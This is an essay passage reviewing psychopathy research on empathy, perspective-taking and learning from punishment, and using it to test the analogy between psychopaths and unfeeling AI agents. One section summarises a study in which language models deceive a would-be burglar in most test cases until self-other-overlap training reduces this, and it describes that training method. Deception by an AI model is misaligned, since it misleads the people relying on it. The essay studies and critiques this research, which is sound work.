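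Those correlations come from humans, who share a biology and grow up among other people. Whatever makes callous people more likely to be impulsive or exploitative may not exist in a machine. Likewise, a prisoner's high score for callousness on the PCL-R gives an assessor some reason to expect high scores on other items, but the purchasing agent's 6 points give no comparable reason to expect the remaining 34.

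### A missing capacity and a damaged one

Fabes and colleagues touch on a deeper difference in discussing AI companions, chatbots designed for a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user. A psychopath's emotional machinery is blunted, but in their view a language model has no such machinery, so evidence about damage to it does not establish what the model is doing.

Nerantzi recognises that psychopaths, as sentient human beings, could in principle have moral emotions but pathologically do not, whereas AI agents cannot have them because they are not sentient. She replies, "Whatever the cause might be, their shared property remains". She adds that the two causes may be more similar than they seem, and cites the 2016 study of callousness and pain tolerance. But a person who feels less pain than usual still feels some, and will still pull his hand off a hot stove.

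Nerantzi's reply is reasonable for her purpose. If a legal theory requires an offender to be capable of guilt, an offender who lacks that capacity fails the requirement, whether the reason is an abnormal brain or the absence of a brain. Psychopaths and machines are alike on this requirement, though the theory might have others that separate them, as Nerantzi allows.

Nerantzi's reply works less well for predicting behaviour, because psychopaths still have other emotions and desires that affect what they do. Her list of moral emotions includes anger and disgust, and many psychopaths feel plenty of anger. They can also be bored, enjoy admiration and want money. She cites a 2024 study suggesting that psychopaths may lack empathy because they have a limited understanding of their own emotions, but this explanation assumes that they have emotions. A man who resents his brother and feels no pity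 for him is dangerous largely because of the resentment. The purchasing agent feels neither pity nor resentment, so its behaviour will depend on its goal and its training.

Lacking feelings can also affect competence differently in a person and a machine. Nerantzi mentions a patient who became emotionally numb and barely able to make trivial decisions because of a brain tumour and surgery. A chess program has no emotions either, but it chooses moves without difficulty because it wasn't designed to depend on emotions. If we predicted the program's behaviour from the patient's, we would wrongly expect it to struggle to choose a move.

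AI companions are a good test of whether a lack of feelings predicts coldness. Fabes and colleagues explain that designers can write a file telling a companion to be terse, to avoid comforting the user, and not to name the user's emotions. People reliably find that companion cold. With different instructions, the same model is warm and attentive. If Fabes and colleagues are right that the model has no feelings in either case, the lack of feelings cannot explain why one companion is cold and the other is warm.

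Fabes and colleagues also point out that an AI companion, having no feelings, does not get tired, defensive, or upset by what it hears, as a person comforting a friend may. They cite a review by Ong and colleagues, who found that people rate AI-written empathic messages more highly than human-written ones and feel better cared for when they receive them, although they think less of the same messages once they learn that an AI wrote them. These findings show that a system can behave kindly in ordinary conversation without affective empathy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an unfeeling machine will be callous by default. They do not show that the system would put someone's welfare first when it had a reason not to.

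Nerantzi's comparison does support the narrower prediction that guilt and pity will not stop the purchasing agent from ruining another saddle-maker. Most human buyers have at least a little of both, so the manufacturer has lost a safeguard it might have taken for granted. Whether the saddle-maker survives will depend on the agent's goal and training, any rules about how it must treat suppliers, and whether a manager reads its messages before they go out.

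## What psychopaths keep and lack in prison experiments on empathy

People who answer Graziano usually say that psychopaths understand what others feel but do not share it. Ben, for example, has normal cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Psychologists have tested both claims, often on prisoners. The results support a looser version, in which psychopaths can usually work out another person's view when they have a reason to, but do so less readily than most people. It is also unclear how much feeling for others they lack.

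### Counting dots in a Connecticut prison

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) started from the puzzle that psychopaths behave as if they never considered what anyone else was thinking, yet successfully predict other people's perspectives in most experiments. These experiments generally ask participants outright what someone else thinks or sees, so they can't show whether participants would have considered it unprompted.

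The researchers worked with 106 men in a high-security prison. Baskin-Sommers assessed them for psychopathy herself because American prisons do not do so on admission. According to an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, 22 were psychopathic and 28 were not, which leaves 56 in between.

Each man looked at computer pictures of an avatar, a human figure dressed as an inmate, standing in a room with dots on the walls. If the avatar faced one dot and had another behind him, the man could see two dots but the avatar could see only one. On some trials the man had to verify how many dots he could see, and on others how many the avatar could see. When all the dots were in front of the avatar, the two counts agreed and the task was easier.

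Most people slow down when the counts differ, whichever question they are answering. Researchers measure the interference by subtracting one response time from another:

interference = time when the counts differ − time when the counts agree

If a man takes 700 milliseconds to verify his own count when the avatar sees the same number, and 760 when the avatar sees fewer, the avatar's view has slowed him by 60 milliseconds.

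| Question | What gets in the way | Name of the effect | Men with higher PCL-R scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many dots does the avatar see? | The man's own view | Egocentric interference | About the usual amount |
| How many dots do you see? | The avatar's view | Altercentric interference | Less than usual |

Altercentric interference occurs when the avatar's view is irrelevant to the question but the man takes account of it anyway, which slows him down. Men with higher PCL-R scores were better at ignoring the avatar's view. When the task required the avatar's perspective, the psychopathic men could judge it accurately. Baskin-Sommers said in a Yale press release, carried by Medical Xpress (2018), that psychopaths seem to consider other people's thoughts only when doing so helps them reach a particular goal.

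Drayton and colleagues also found that the men who showed less altercentric interference tended to have more assault charges. This makes it less likely that the effect exists only in the laboratory, but we can't tell from a correlation whether ignoring other people's views contributes to assaults or whether both come from something else.

Graziano's defence was that psychopaths know other people have minds but do not perceive this automatically. The dot task partly supports this. It does not support his stronger remark that other people are "mechanical objects" to them, because the men could take the avatar's view when asked, and the effect was smaller in higher scorers but not absent. The man selling a car with a failing gearbox could easily track what his buyer had heard, but he might attend less to what the buyer's children were thinking, because they were not buying the car.

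### What the dots leave open

The task involves no emotion, and nobody in the picture is hurt or frightened. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, describes how Drayton and colleagues connect their result with callousness. A psychopath who doesn't spontaneously consider other people's perspectives may avoid processing the emotional consequences of what he does to them, and so never get as far as deciding whether to care. This plausibly explains some thoughtless harm, but not harm that requires sustained thought about the victim, such as spending weeks conning a widow out of her savings.

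Psychologists also disagree about whether altercentric interference has anything to do with minds. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student research project that set out to repeat the work outside prison, notes that other researchers found similar effects with an arrow in place of the avatar. Perhaps the avatar's face merely directs attention towards one wall, as an arrow would, and the viewer counts the dots there first. If so, prisoners with high scores are less easily distracted by a pointing object, and we would learn little from their results about how they regard people.

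Other experiments suggest that the effect is at least partly social. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which the central figure was a person, an arrow or a two-coloured block. All three caused interference, but the person caused the most, and the size of the effect correlated with participants' self-reported empathy only when the figure was a person. In another experiment, White participants took the perspective of a White avatar more often than that of a Black one. A purely directional explanation would not predict this difference, since both avatars face the same way. The effect probably has a social part and a directional part, and Drayton's prison data do not show which part is smaller in psychopaths.

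Another possibility, which some researchers, including Baskin-Sommers, favor, is that psychopaths have an exaggerated "attention bottleneck" that admits information relevant to their goal and keeps out the rest. This would explain why the avatar's view did not interfere. It fits less well with the normal egocentric interference, because a man who could filter out all irrelevant information should also have been able to filter out his own view when asked about the avatar's. But his own view may have been harder to ignore.

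### Empathy on request

Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, looked for the same contrast in emotion using functional MRI, which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in blood oxygen. Watching someone being hurt activates some of the regions that are active when you are hurt yourself. Neuroscientists call this vicarious activation, and many treat it as a sign of affective empathy.

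The experiment compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 control subjects and had three parts:

1. The participants watched short films of two people's hands. One hand touched the other in a loving, painful, socially rejecting or neutral way. In a press release reprinted in Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, Meffert explains that her team asked them to watch as they would watch one of their favourite films.
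2. The participants watched again, with instructions to feel with the people in the films.
3. They experienced similar interactions themselves, so that the researchers could find which regions each person used for his own experience.

During the first viewing, those regions responded less strongly in the offenders than in the controls. The difference became much smaller with the instruction to empathise. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathy is not simply an inability to produce vicarious activation, because the offenders produced less of it spontaneously but a relatively normal amount when they tried.

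If that is right, the usual description of Ben needs changing. He doesn't wince when Anna shuts her finger in the drawer, but he might if someone asked him to imagine how it felt. He would be more like someone who can read but never opens a book than like someone who is colour-blind, which was Cleckley's comparison. He might care little because he seldom uses his empathy, or he might seldom use it because he gets nothing from it.

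This result supports the reply that psychopaths are conscious but callous. That reply is an objection to the idea that consciousness is enough for care. The result also counts against a fallback open to defenders of Graziano, that affective empathy is enough. If psychopaths have a usable capacity for affective empathy and still treat people callously, then having the capacity is not enough. Something has to engage it at the right moment, when nobody is giving instructions and the person may gain from not feeling sorry for someone.

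That argument depends on Meffert and colleagues' interpretation of the scans, which a review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, calls somewhat speculative. More activity in a region that also responds to pain does not prove that the offender felt anything on the other person's behalf. He may have paid closer attention to the film, or imagined the slap on his own hand without any concern for the person who was slapped. The sample was also small.

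In a larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners. Of these, 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The prisoners looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined the injury happening either to themselves or to someone else.

Men with high scores responded much like the others when they imagined the injury as their own, but unusually when they imagined it happening to another person. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, a review that covers both experiments, reports that the response in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion, was weaker in men with higher scores on the interpersonal and affective traits. Decety and colleagues state their conclusion in the study's subtitle, "imagining another in pain does not evoke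 empathy".

An instruction brought the offenders closer to normal in Meffert and colleagues' experiment, but apparently not in Decety and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the instructions were different. Meffert and colleagues asked people to feel with an actor, whereas Decety and colleagues asked them to imagine an injury happening to someone else, which a person can do with some detachment. The comparison groups also differed. Decety and colleagues compared prisoners with other prisoners, so imprisonment alone is unlikely to explain their result.

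A small experiment by Arbuckle and Shane supports Meffert. They asked 22 parolees to increase their concern for people in pain, and activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy. It also rose when they looked only at the parolees with high PCL-R ratings, though a sample of 22 cannot have included many of them.

Findings on autism pose a further difficulty for Meffert's interpretation. In *Reply*, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) respond to a letter from Gillespie and colleagues. They say the letter summarises data suggesting that in autism, too, vicarious activations can be relatively normal when the instructions encourage them and abnormal when they do not. They saw this as an opportunity to understand empathy better. But if psychopathic and autistic people share this pattern, and only psychopathic people are known for callousness, the pattern cannot fully explain callousness.

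*Feeling, caring, knowing* compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and other boys. Each boy said how much he would care about the results of an aggressive act, including the victim's feelings. The boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than both other groups, especially when the aggression was a deliberate means of getting something. They also attributed less fear to themselves, which relates to the evidence on fear and learning from punishment. Asking directly about caring distinguished the groups in a way that the scans perhaps do not.

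### How large the differences are

Single experiments with a few dozen prisoners can mislead, so it helps to pool them. In *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, Burghart and Mier (2022) combined 72 articles covering 15,016 participants. They included only studies that measured empathy with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index or emotional self-awareness with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, both of which are self-report questionnaires.

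| What people reported about themselves | Correlation with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern: compassion for someone who is suffering | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Perspective taking: a tendency to adopt others' points of view | −0.22 | −0.27 to −0.17 |
| Personal distress: upset at seeing others suffer | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.08 |
| Fantasy: involvement with characters in books and films | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
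| Alexithymia: trouble recognising and describing one's own feelings | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

Empathic concern is the closest of these to affective empathy, and perspective taking is part of cognitive empathy. Both correlate negatively with psychopathy, the difference between the two correlations is small, and their confidence intervals overlap. On the usual description of psychopaths, empathic concern should instead have a strong negative correlation and perspective taking should have none.

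Neither correlation is large. If we picked two people at random from a population in which these traits were normally distributed, the more psychopathic one would report less empathic concern about 59% of the time and less perspective taking about 57% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if psychopathy were unrelated to empathy.

Burghart and Mier describe their results as consistent with another meta-analysis from the same year, by Campos and colleagues, which included a wider range of empathy measures. That meta-analysis also found the largest deficit in empathic concern and some deficit in cognitive empathy.

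A successful con man who scores below average on the perspective-taking questionnaire may still be perfectly able to take other people's perspectives. The questionnaire measures habits, so a man who rarely considers anyone else's point of view could truthfully give himself a low score, then do well on a test that requires him to consider it. Drayton and colleagues found the same gap between ability and habit in their dot experiment.

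Some researchers instead distinguish between understanding thoughts and understanding feelings. Dolan and Fullam gave offenders stories about a faux pas, such as a tactless remark. The psychopathic offenders recognised and understood the mistake as well as a matched control group did, but they were worse at understanding how it made people feel. They would therefore be competent at working out what Anna believes about her finger, but worse at working out her fear.

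Other results contradict even this. In *Socioemotional processing of morally-laden behavior and their consequences on others*, 155 offenders watched short clips of one person helping or harming another, then were asked what each person felt. Inmates with high psychopathy scores identified the emotion of the person helped or harmed more accurately than controls did. Some studies of emotion recognition have found that psychopaths have trouble with negative emotions only, others that they have trouble with all emotions, and others that they perform normally or better than normal.

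Psychopaths usually pass tests of what someone else sees or believes, but the results on recognising feelings are mixed, and they report using cognitive empathy less than other people do. Their affective empathy seems more clearly reduced. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, includes a study by Lockwood and colleagues of 110 adults aged 18 to 33. People with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective, and people with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. This is the clean separation assumed in the reply to Graziano, but the participants were volunteers from the community, not prisoners.

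### Trouble reading one's own feelings

Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, offers a different explanation of why psychopaths lack empathy. According to the Max Planck Society's *Psychopaths*, an article about Burghart's later research, people with marked alexithymia tend to experience their feelings as purely physical, so they notice emotional tension only as discomfort or pain. If Ben cannot tell when he himself is afraid, he may find it hard to empathize with Anna when she is.

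This is the idea behind the 2024 study that Nerantzi cites, and it has something in common with Graziano's theory that we use a model of our own attention to understand other people's. If the idea were correct, an engineer building an empathic machine would have to begin with the machine's own emotions and its ability to recognise them.

The evidence for using alexithymia, or trouble reading one's own feelings, to explain the cold, controlled psychopath is modest. Some of the studies pooled by Burghart and Mier separate primary psychopathy, which combines coldness with low anxiety, from secondary psychopathy, in which people are anxious and have more general behaviour problems. Alexithymia had a correlation of 0.28 with the primary kind and 0.43 with the secondary kind, so it is more typical of the volatile offender than of the calm strategist to whom Nerantzi compares an AI agent. Lockwood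 and colleagues also found that alexithymia and psychopathic traits were each independently related to how much people shared others' feelings. If alexithymia were the whole cause, psychopathic traits should have added nothing once the researchers had accounted for it.

### The sceptics

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths argued in 2017 that philosophers who use psychopaths as evidence have read the research selectively. For example, a philosopher could cite Meffert's experiment alone to claim that psychopaths have an empathy switch, or Decety's alone to claim that they are unable to empathise. In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths argued that there is only weak evidence that an emotional deficit explains psychopathy.

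Some of the figures in Burghart and Mier support the sceptics. Of the 87 samples behind the correlations in the table, 66 came from the general population and only 17 from prisons. In the studies that used the PCL or its revised and screening versions, the relationship between psychopathy and empathy disappeared. Factor 1, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, had a correlation of −0.02 with both empathic concern and perspective taking, so the men whom trained assessors considered cold did not describe themselves as any less compassionate.

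There are at least two possible explanations for this. Prisoners may exaggerate their compassion or misjudge how much they have, and questionnaire answers from a man who scores 2 for pathological lying are hard to trust. Or the link between psychopathy and missing empathy may be weaker than most people think. These estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, since each rests on only six or seven results and the confidence interval for empathic concern runs from −0.29 to 0.26.

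Meanness, one of the three triarchic traits, had one of the strongest correlations with empathic concern (−0.62). But the meanness scale includes questions about callousness, so the correlation may partly come from people answering similar questions on both questionnaires. Burghart and Mier acknowledge that this overlap could have inflated their results. They doubt that it explains all of them, because affective empathy is also lower in people with more psychopathic traits when experiments measure it through behaviour.

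*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) pooled 12 laboratory studies of male offenders and found that responses to threat had a correlation of −0.22 with Factor 1 but essentially none with Factor 2. This suggests a modest emotional difference between cold offenders and merely antisocial ones.

If the sceptics are largely right and psychopaths' emotions are close to normal, the basic reply to Graziano still holds, because nobody in this dispute denies that some conscious people knowingly harm others and do not care enough to stop. But a single missing component in a mind that otherwise works perfectly would no longer explain their behaviour.

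The analogy with AI would be weakened more. Its second premise was that psychopaths lack certain feelings and do harm because of it. If callous people have roughly the same feelings as everyone else, something else causes their conduct, perhaps what they want or what they have got used to. An unfeeling machine would then not resemble them in the way that matters, and giving it feelings would not remove the danger. I think the evidence favours the more cautious conclusion that cold psychopaths have somewhat weaker emotional responses to other people, but that these differences are too small and variable to explain most of what they do.

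### Building perspective-taking that a machine cannot switch off

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Cameron Berg drew on the prison research to argue that engineers should avoid reproducing low altercentric interference in advanced AI. He treated it as a signature of the socially detached side of psychopathy. On this view, the danger is optional perspective-taking. A machine that considered other people's points of view only when this served its goal would resemble Drayton's prisoners, who could take the avatar's view when the task called for it but otherwise largely ignored it.

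The rule has some appeal even if the dot task is partly about arrows, because a machine that never considers how its actions look to the people affected will miss a good deal of harm. But automatic perspective-taking would only supply information. If the purchasing agent from the bicycle factory noticed that a saddle-maker was worried about going bankrupt, it could use this either to offer better terms or to press for a bigger discount.

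AE Studio, the company that collaborated with Graziano, has tried something closer to affective empathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), of which Berg is a co-author, takes its inspiration from the overlap that neuroscientists see when people watch others in pain. The method trains a language model to represent other people more as it represents itself:

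1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one refers to the model and the other to somebody else. One might concern an object that "you" want, and its partner an object that Bob wants.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record its internal activity, which they call A_self and A_other.
3. They calculate a number, D(A_self, A_other), that measures how much the two patterns differ.
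4. They adjust the model's weights to make D smaller, and repeat.

The training included nothing about honesty or kindness. The researchers trained three models five times each, with different random starting points, in about 65 minutes altogether. They then tested each trained version on 250 examples of a scenario in which a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter. One room contains something expensive and the other something cheap. The model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap one.

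Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model (7 billion parameters). In the two larger models (27 billion and 78 billion), they fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%, respectively. The paper reports little or no loss of general ability.

This small intervention had large effects, but the scenario is a strange test of empathy. Most people would lie to a burglar, and few would call that psychopathic. The trained models became more honest by telling a thief where the valuables were, which would harm the owner. Reducing the difference between self and other may have made the models less likely to treat Bob as an opponent, or blurred the distinction between their own goals and his.

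That distinction matters. The toddler who cries because Anna is crying has plenty of overlap between self and other but can't help with her finger. To comfort Anna well, a model would need to respond to her pain as something that mattered, while keeping track of the fact that the pain was hers and that she might not have the model's information about treating a fracture.

The method does have one feature that Berg's rule calls for. Training changes the weights that the model uses for every answer, so the overlap does not depend on anyone asking the model to empathise, as Meffert asked her offenders to. The method also requires no assumption about whether the model feels anything, since D compares patterns of activity. A better test of whether the training produces something like care would let the model gain by deceiving a person who had done nothing wrong, and check whether it still told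 the truth.

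## Lykken's shock experiment and learning from punishment

Someone who cares little about other people may still behave well because he fears the consequences of behaving badly. In the 1950s David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed that psychopaths have too little of this fear, too. According to his low-fear hypothesis, most people become anxious when they are about to repeat something that has brought them pain or trouble, and the anxiety holds them back, but a psychopath stays calm and goes ahead. If learning from punishment always depends on fear, training an unfeeling machine with penalties would do little to change its behaviour.

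### The maze and the buzzer

People with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality varied so much that Lykken (1957) had trouble choosing a sample. He gave psychologists 14 of Cleckley's criteria and asked which inmates at their institutions fitted them best. He called these inmates primary sociopaths and compared them with "neurotic" sociopaths, who had the same diagnosis but fitted Cleckley's description less well, and with people who were not psychopaths.

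The Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998*, a citation for a prize Lykken won late in his career, describes how he built a "mental maze" from parts of a pinball machine. The maze had 20 steps, and at each step the subject chose one of four levers. The correct lever took him to the next step, and one of the three wrong levers gave him an electric shock. He could learn the correct route without noticing which wrong levers gave shocks, because none of the wrong levers moved him forward.

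Suppose a subject makes 60 mistakes while learning the route. If the shocks have no effect on his choices, about 20 of those mistakes will bring a shock. If he learns to fear the levers that shock him, a larger share of his mistakes will be on the harmless levers.

The psychopaths learned the correct levers as quickly as the control subjects, so they were paying attention and could remember. But they were worse at avoiding the shock. Psychologists call this a deficit in passive avoidance, which means learning not to do something because it has led to punishment.

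Lykken also sounded a buzzer before giving a shock and measured the electrical conductance of the subject's skin, which rises with sweating. The psychopaths' skin conductance rose less in anticipation of the shock. Hare and others have since repeated this result many times, according to the Society for Psychophysiological Research. The low-fear hypothesis explains both findings.

*Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes how researchers think people learn from punishment. A bad outcome makes a person afraid, and he comes to associate the fear with what he did to cause the outcome. Some of the fear returns when he is about to do it again. If he felt little fear the first time, he forms a weak association and has less to stop him.

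Lykken expected psychopaths to learn poorly from punishment only where anxiety was the sole means of learning to avoid it. A psychopath can still work out that a stove is hot and keep his hand away. To avoid the maze's shocks this way, he would have had to memorise 20 shocked levers on top of the 20 correct ones.

The kind of punishment may also matter. In 1970 Schmauk used a modified version of Lykken's task with three punishments: a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", and a loss of money. Primary psychopaths showed a weaker skin response than control subjects before a possible shock or rebuke, but not before a possible loss of money. Perhaps the psychopaths could anticipate punishment well enough only when they minded it.

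### Eight numbers on a screen

Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, used points instead of shocks and varied the size of the punishment. They compared 19 psychopathic individuals with 21 others, all assessed on the PCL-R. On each trial a number appeared on a screen and the participant chose whether to press a key. Each of the eight numbers appeared ten times, in random order. Pressing for four of them won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Participants could only find out which numbers won points and which lost them by pressing.

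Someone who pressed on all 80 trials would finish with nothing, because the gains and losses would cancel out. Someone who pressed for every winning number, and stopped pressing for each losing number after one loss, would finish 36,909 points ahead.

Participants could make a passive avoidance error, by pressing for a losing number, or an omission error, by failing to press for a winning one. The number of points to be won affected performance in both groups, but the number to be lost affected only the comparison group. The psychopaths made more passive avoidance errors overall, and a loss of 2,000 points deterred them no more reliably than a loss of 1.

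Larger gains affected the psychopaths, so indifference to points doesn't explain the result. Neither does a general difficulty with learning, which should have affected their response to gains as well. Blair and colleagues interpreted the result as a specific problem with emotional learning. The groups were small, though, and the study could easily have missed a weak effect of punishment size among 19 people.

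### Fear or attention

Joseph Newman and his colleagues explain these results with their response modulation hypothesis, that psychopaths who are pursuing a goal have trouble shifting their attention to information that should make them change course. For example, a psychopathic burglar who is already forcing a window may ignore a light that comes on next door, even though he would have gone home if he had seen it before he started. This hypothesis is closely related to the attention bottleneck that might explain why Drayton's prisoners ignored the avatar's view.

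*Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 60 prisoners had to learn when to respond in a computer task, with money at stake. When they could either win or lose money, the psychopaths made more passive avoidance errors than the others. When they could only lose money, the psychopaths did as well as the others, which is hard to explain if they are simply insensitive to punishment.

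Later experiments measured fear through the startle reflex. A sudden noise startles people more when they are already afraid, so the increase in startle indicates how much a threat has affected them. Newman, Curtin and colleagues (2010), in *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders*, measured startle while prisoners faced a cue that warned of a shock. Psychopathic prisoners had a normal fear response when the task required attention to the cue, but a weaker response than other prisoners when it directed their attention to something else.

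In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011), Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman tested 87 prisoners. They independently varied whether the men focused on the threat or on something else, and whether the threat appeared early or late. The psychopaths' fear response was weak in only one of the four conditions, where they were already concentrating on something else when the threat appeared.

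These experiments are hard for a simple version of the low-fear hypothesis to explain, because a person who can't feel fear should not start feeling it when he looks at a particular part of a screen. But the attention theory has difficulties too. When Lykken sounded his buzzer, his subjects had little else to attend to, and the psychopaths still showed a weaker skin response. Blair's participants saw one number at a time and lost their points as soon as they pressed, so they could hardly have overlooked the punishment, although the hope of winning may have distracted them from it.

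Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled the research and found an average correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and problems of this kind. This small to medium effect is about the size of the link between Factor 1 and weak responses to threat in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, so neither theory accounts for most of what distinguishes psychopaths. A third explanation, that psychopaths are just bad at stopping themselves, has even less support. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 1,394 participants, found a correlation of −0.14 between psychopathy and the ability to withhold a response.

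If Newman is right, a psychopath can feel fear, but it doesn't influence him while he is pursuing a goal. The analogy would then be with an AI that pursues its goal without checking for side effects. Engineers could correct that fault by making the AI check for them, without giving it feelings.

### Reacting to a threat and feeling afraid

Startle and sweating are only indirect measures of what a person feels. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil pointed out in 2016 that most studies had used the word "fear" for several different things. They separated automatic threat detection and the body's response to a threat from the conscious experience of fear, then reviewed and pooled the evidence on each.

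A review found good evidence that psychopaths are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but much weaker evidence that they feel less afraid. Medical Xpress' *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger* (2016), a university press release, calls this "proof" that psychopaths can feel fear. That overstates the review's findings, because few studies had measured the experience of fear well, and a lack of good evidence for a deficit isn't evidence that fear is normal.

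In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, criminals with high psychopathy scores saw pictures of faces, some of which signalled that something unpleasant would follow. The men with the weakest skin responses still rated the faces that signalled this as more negative than the safe ones. They may have felt afraid without the usual bodily reaction. The researchers suggest that some of the men may instead have copied the response they thought a normal person would give.

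Even the bodily findings are inconsistent. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, primary psychopaths learned to respond to the threat normally, and the weak responses came from secondary psychopaths. Lykken's theory predicts roughly the opposite, since it holds that primary sociopaths lack fear. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach* proposes that some people with psychopathic traits may find fear pleasant and approach frightening things partly for enjoyment. If so, a threat could encourage them to continue what they are doing.

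So the analogy's second premise, that psychopaths do harm because they lack certain feelings, is doubtful for fear as well as for empathy. Some psychopaths may feel fear but fail to use it to learn from punishment. If so, fear isn't enough for such learning, and the example of artificial learners suggests that it isn't necessary either.

### Negative reward

In reinforcement learning, engineers assign a number, called a reward, to what a system does, and training makes the actions that earn high rewards more likely. A negative reward is an aversive signal, meaning an internal signal that makes an agent less likely to repeat or continue an action. One of the simplest learning rules is:

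V ← V + a(r − V)

Here V is the learner's current estimate of what an action is worth, and r is the reward it has just received. The prediction error is r − V. The learning rate a, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward.

Suppose two learners start with V = 0 and pressing a key always brings a reward of −1. The fast learner has a = 0.3 and the slow learner has a = 0.03. After one punishment, the fast learner's estimate is 0 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0) = −0.3. After a second, it is −0.3 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.3) = −0.51.

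| Punishments so far | V for the fast learner (a = 0.3) | V for the slow learner (a = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.76 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −0.83 | −0.14 |

Suppose that pressing also has a fixed pull of +0.5, and that a learner presses as long as the pull and V add up to more than zero. After five punishments, the fast learner's total is −0.33, so it stops, while the slow learner's is +0.36, so it continues. If free to stop earlier, the fast learner would have stopped after two punishments, but the slow learner needs 23. In an experiment like Blair's, where each number appears only ten times, the slow learner would keep pressing for a losing number until the end.

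The slow learner behaves somewhat like a psychopath, and the fast learner like most other people, but neither is afraid. The fast learner learns better because an engineer chose a larger value of *a*, and the rule works without a racing heart or an unpleasant experience. Lykken limited his prediction to cases in which people could only learn through anxiety, and a machine that uses this rule can learn without it.

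The rule also helps to distinguish four possible explanations of what goes wrong in psychopaths. The first is a low learning rate, though a prisoner who was only slow to learn would eventually stop pressing. The second is that punishments affect them less. If a loss of 1 affects a learner like a loss of 0.4, V can never fall below −0.4, and the learner will keep pressing however often it loses. The third is an unusually strong pull. With a pull of 0.9, even the fast learner would still be pressing after five punishments. The fourth is Newman's theory that the psychopath may have learned the right value of V but fail to take it into account while he is concentrating on a reward. All four faults lead to too much pressing, so researchers can't identify the cause by counting errors.

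None of these versions fits Blair's results perfectly. The psychopaths seemed to ignore the size of a loss, but the slow learner in the example would stop after 10 punishments instead of 23 if each punishment were doubled. It would treat all losses alike only if it had some further fault, such as registering that it had lost but not how much.

Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, fitted a more elaborate version of the rule to people's choices. In their first experiment, 43 Japanese undergraduates, 21 with high psychopathic traits and 22 with low ones, saw four abstract images and had to learn when to press a key. For two images the right choice usually won 10 yen, and for the other two it usually prevented a loss of 10 yen. They also tested 55 students with a range of scores. The low-fear hypothesis predicts that psychopathic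 people will have a low learning rate for losses, while response modulation predicts that they will learn more from rewards than from punishments.

The two groups of students made about the same number of errors, but the model showed a difference in how they learned. Students with high psychopathic traits learned less when they expected to lose money and didn't, but they learned normally from actual losses. This is not quite what the low-fear hypothesis predicted. They may have got less relief from escaping a loss, and so had less reason to repeat the choice that avoided it. They were students who had filled in a questionnaire, though, and may not be a good guide to prisoners.

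### What negative reward shares with fear

*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes fear as the state that accompanies the anticipation of a bad outcome and promotes avoidance. A low value of V similarly reflects the penalties that have followed an action and makes the learner avoid that action. If fear were nothing more than this, the fast learner would be afraid of the key.

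Human fear also has the other components of an emotion, including an unpleasant feeling. It doesn't depend on having been hurt. A hiker who has been warned about bears may fear them without ever having met one. The fast learner's low estimate affects only one decision, and the learner must receive the penalty before it can learn from it. Engineers can build more capable agents that predict penalties before receiving them, and language models may contain patterns related to fear, but ordinary learning from negative reward needs neither.

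The minus sign doesn't affect what the learner learns, either. Suppose not pressing earns 0 and pressing earns −1. If an engineer adds 1 to both rewards, not pressing earns 1 and pressing earns 0. The learner still prefers not pressing by the same amount, although it never receives a negative number. A child, however, experiences a slap differently from a missed treat, even if both teach the same lesson.

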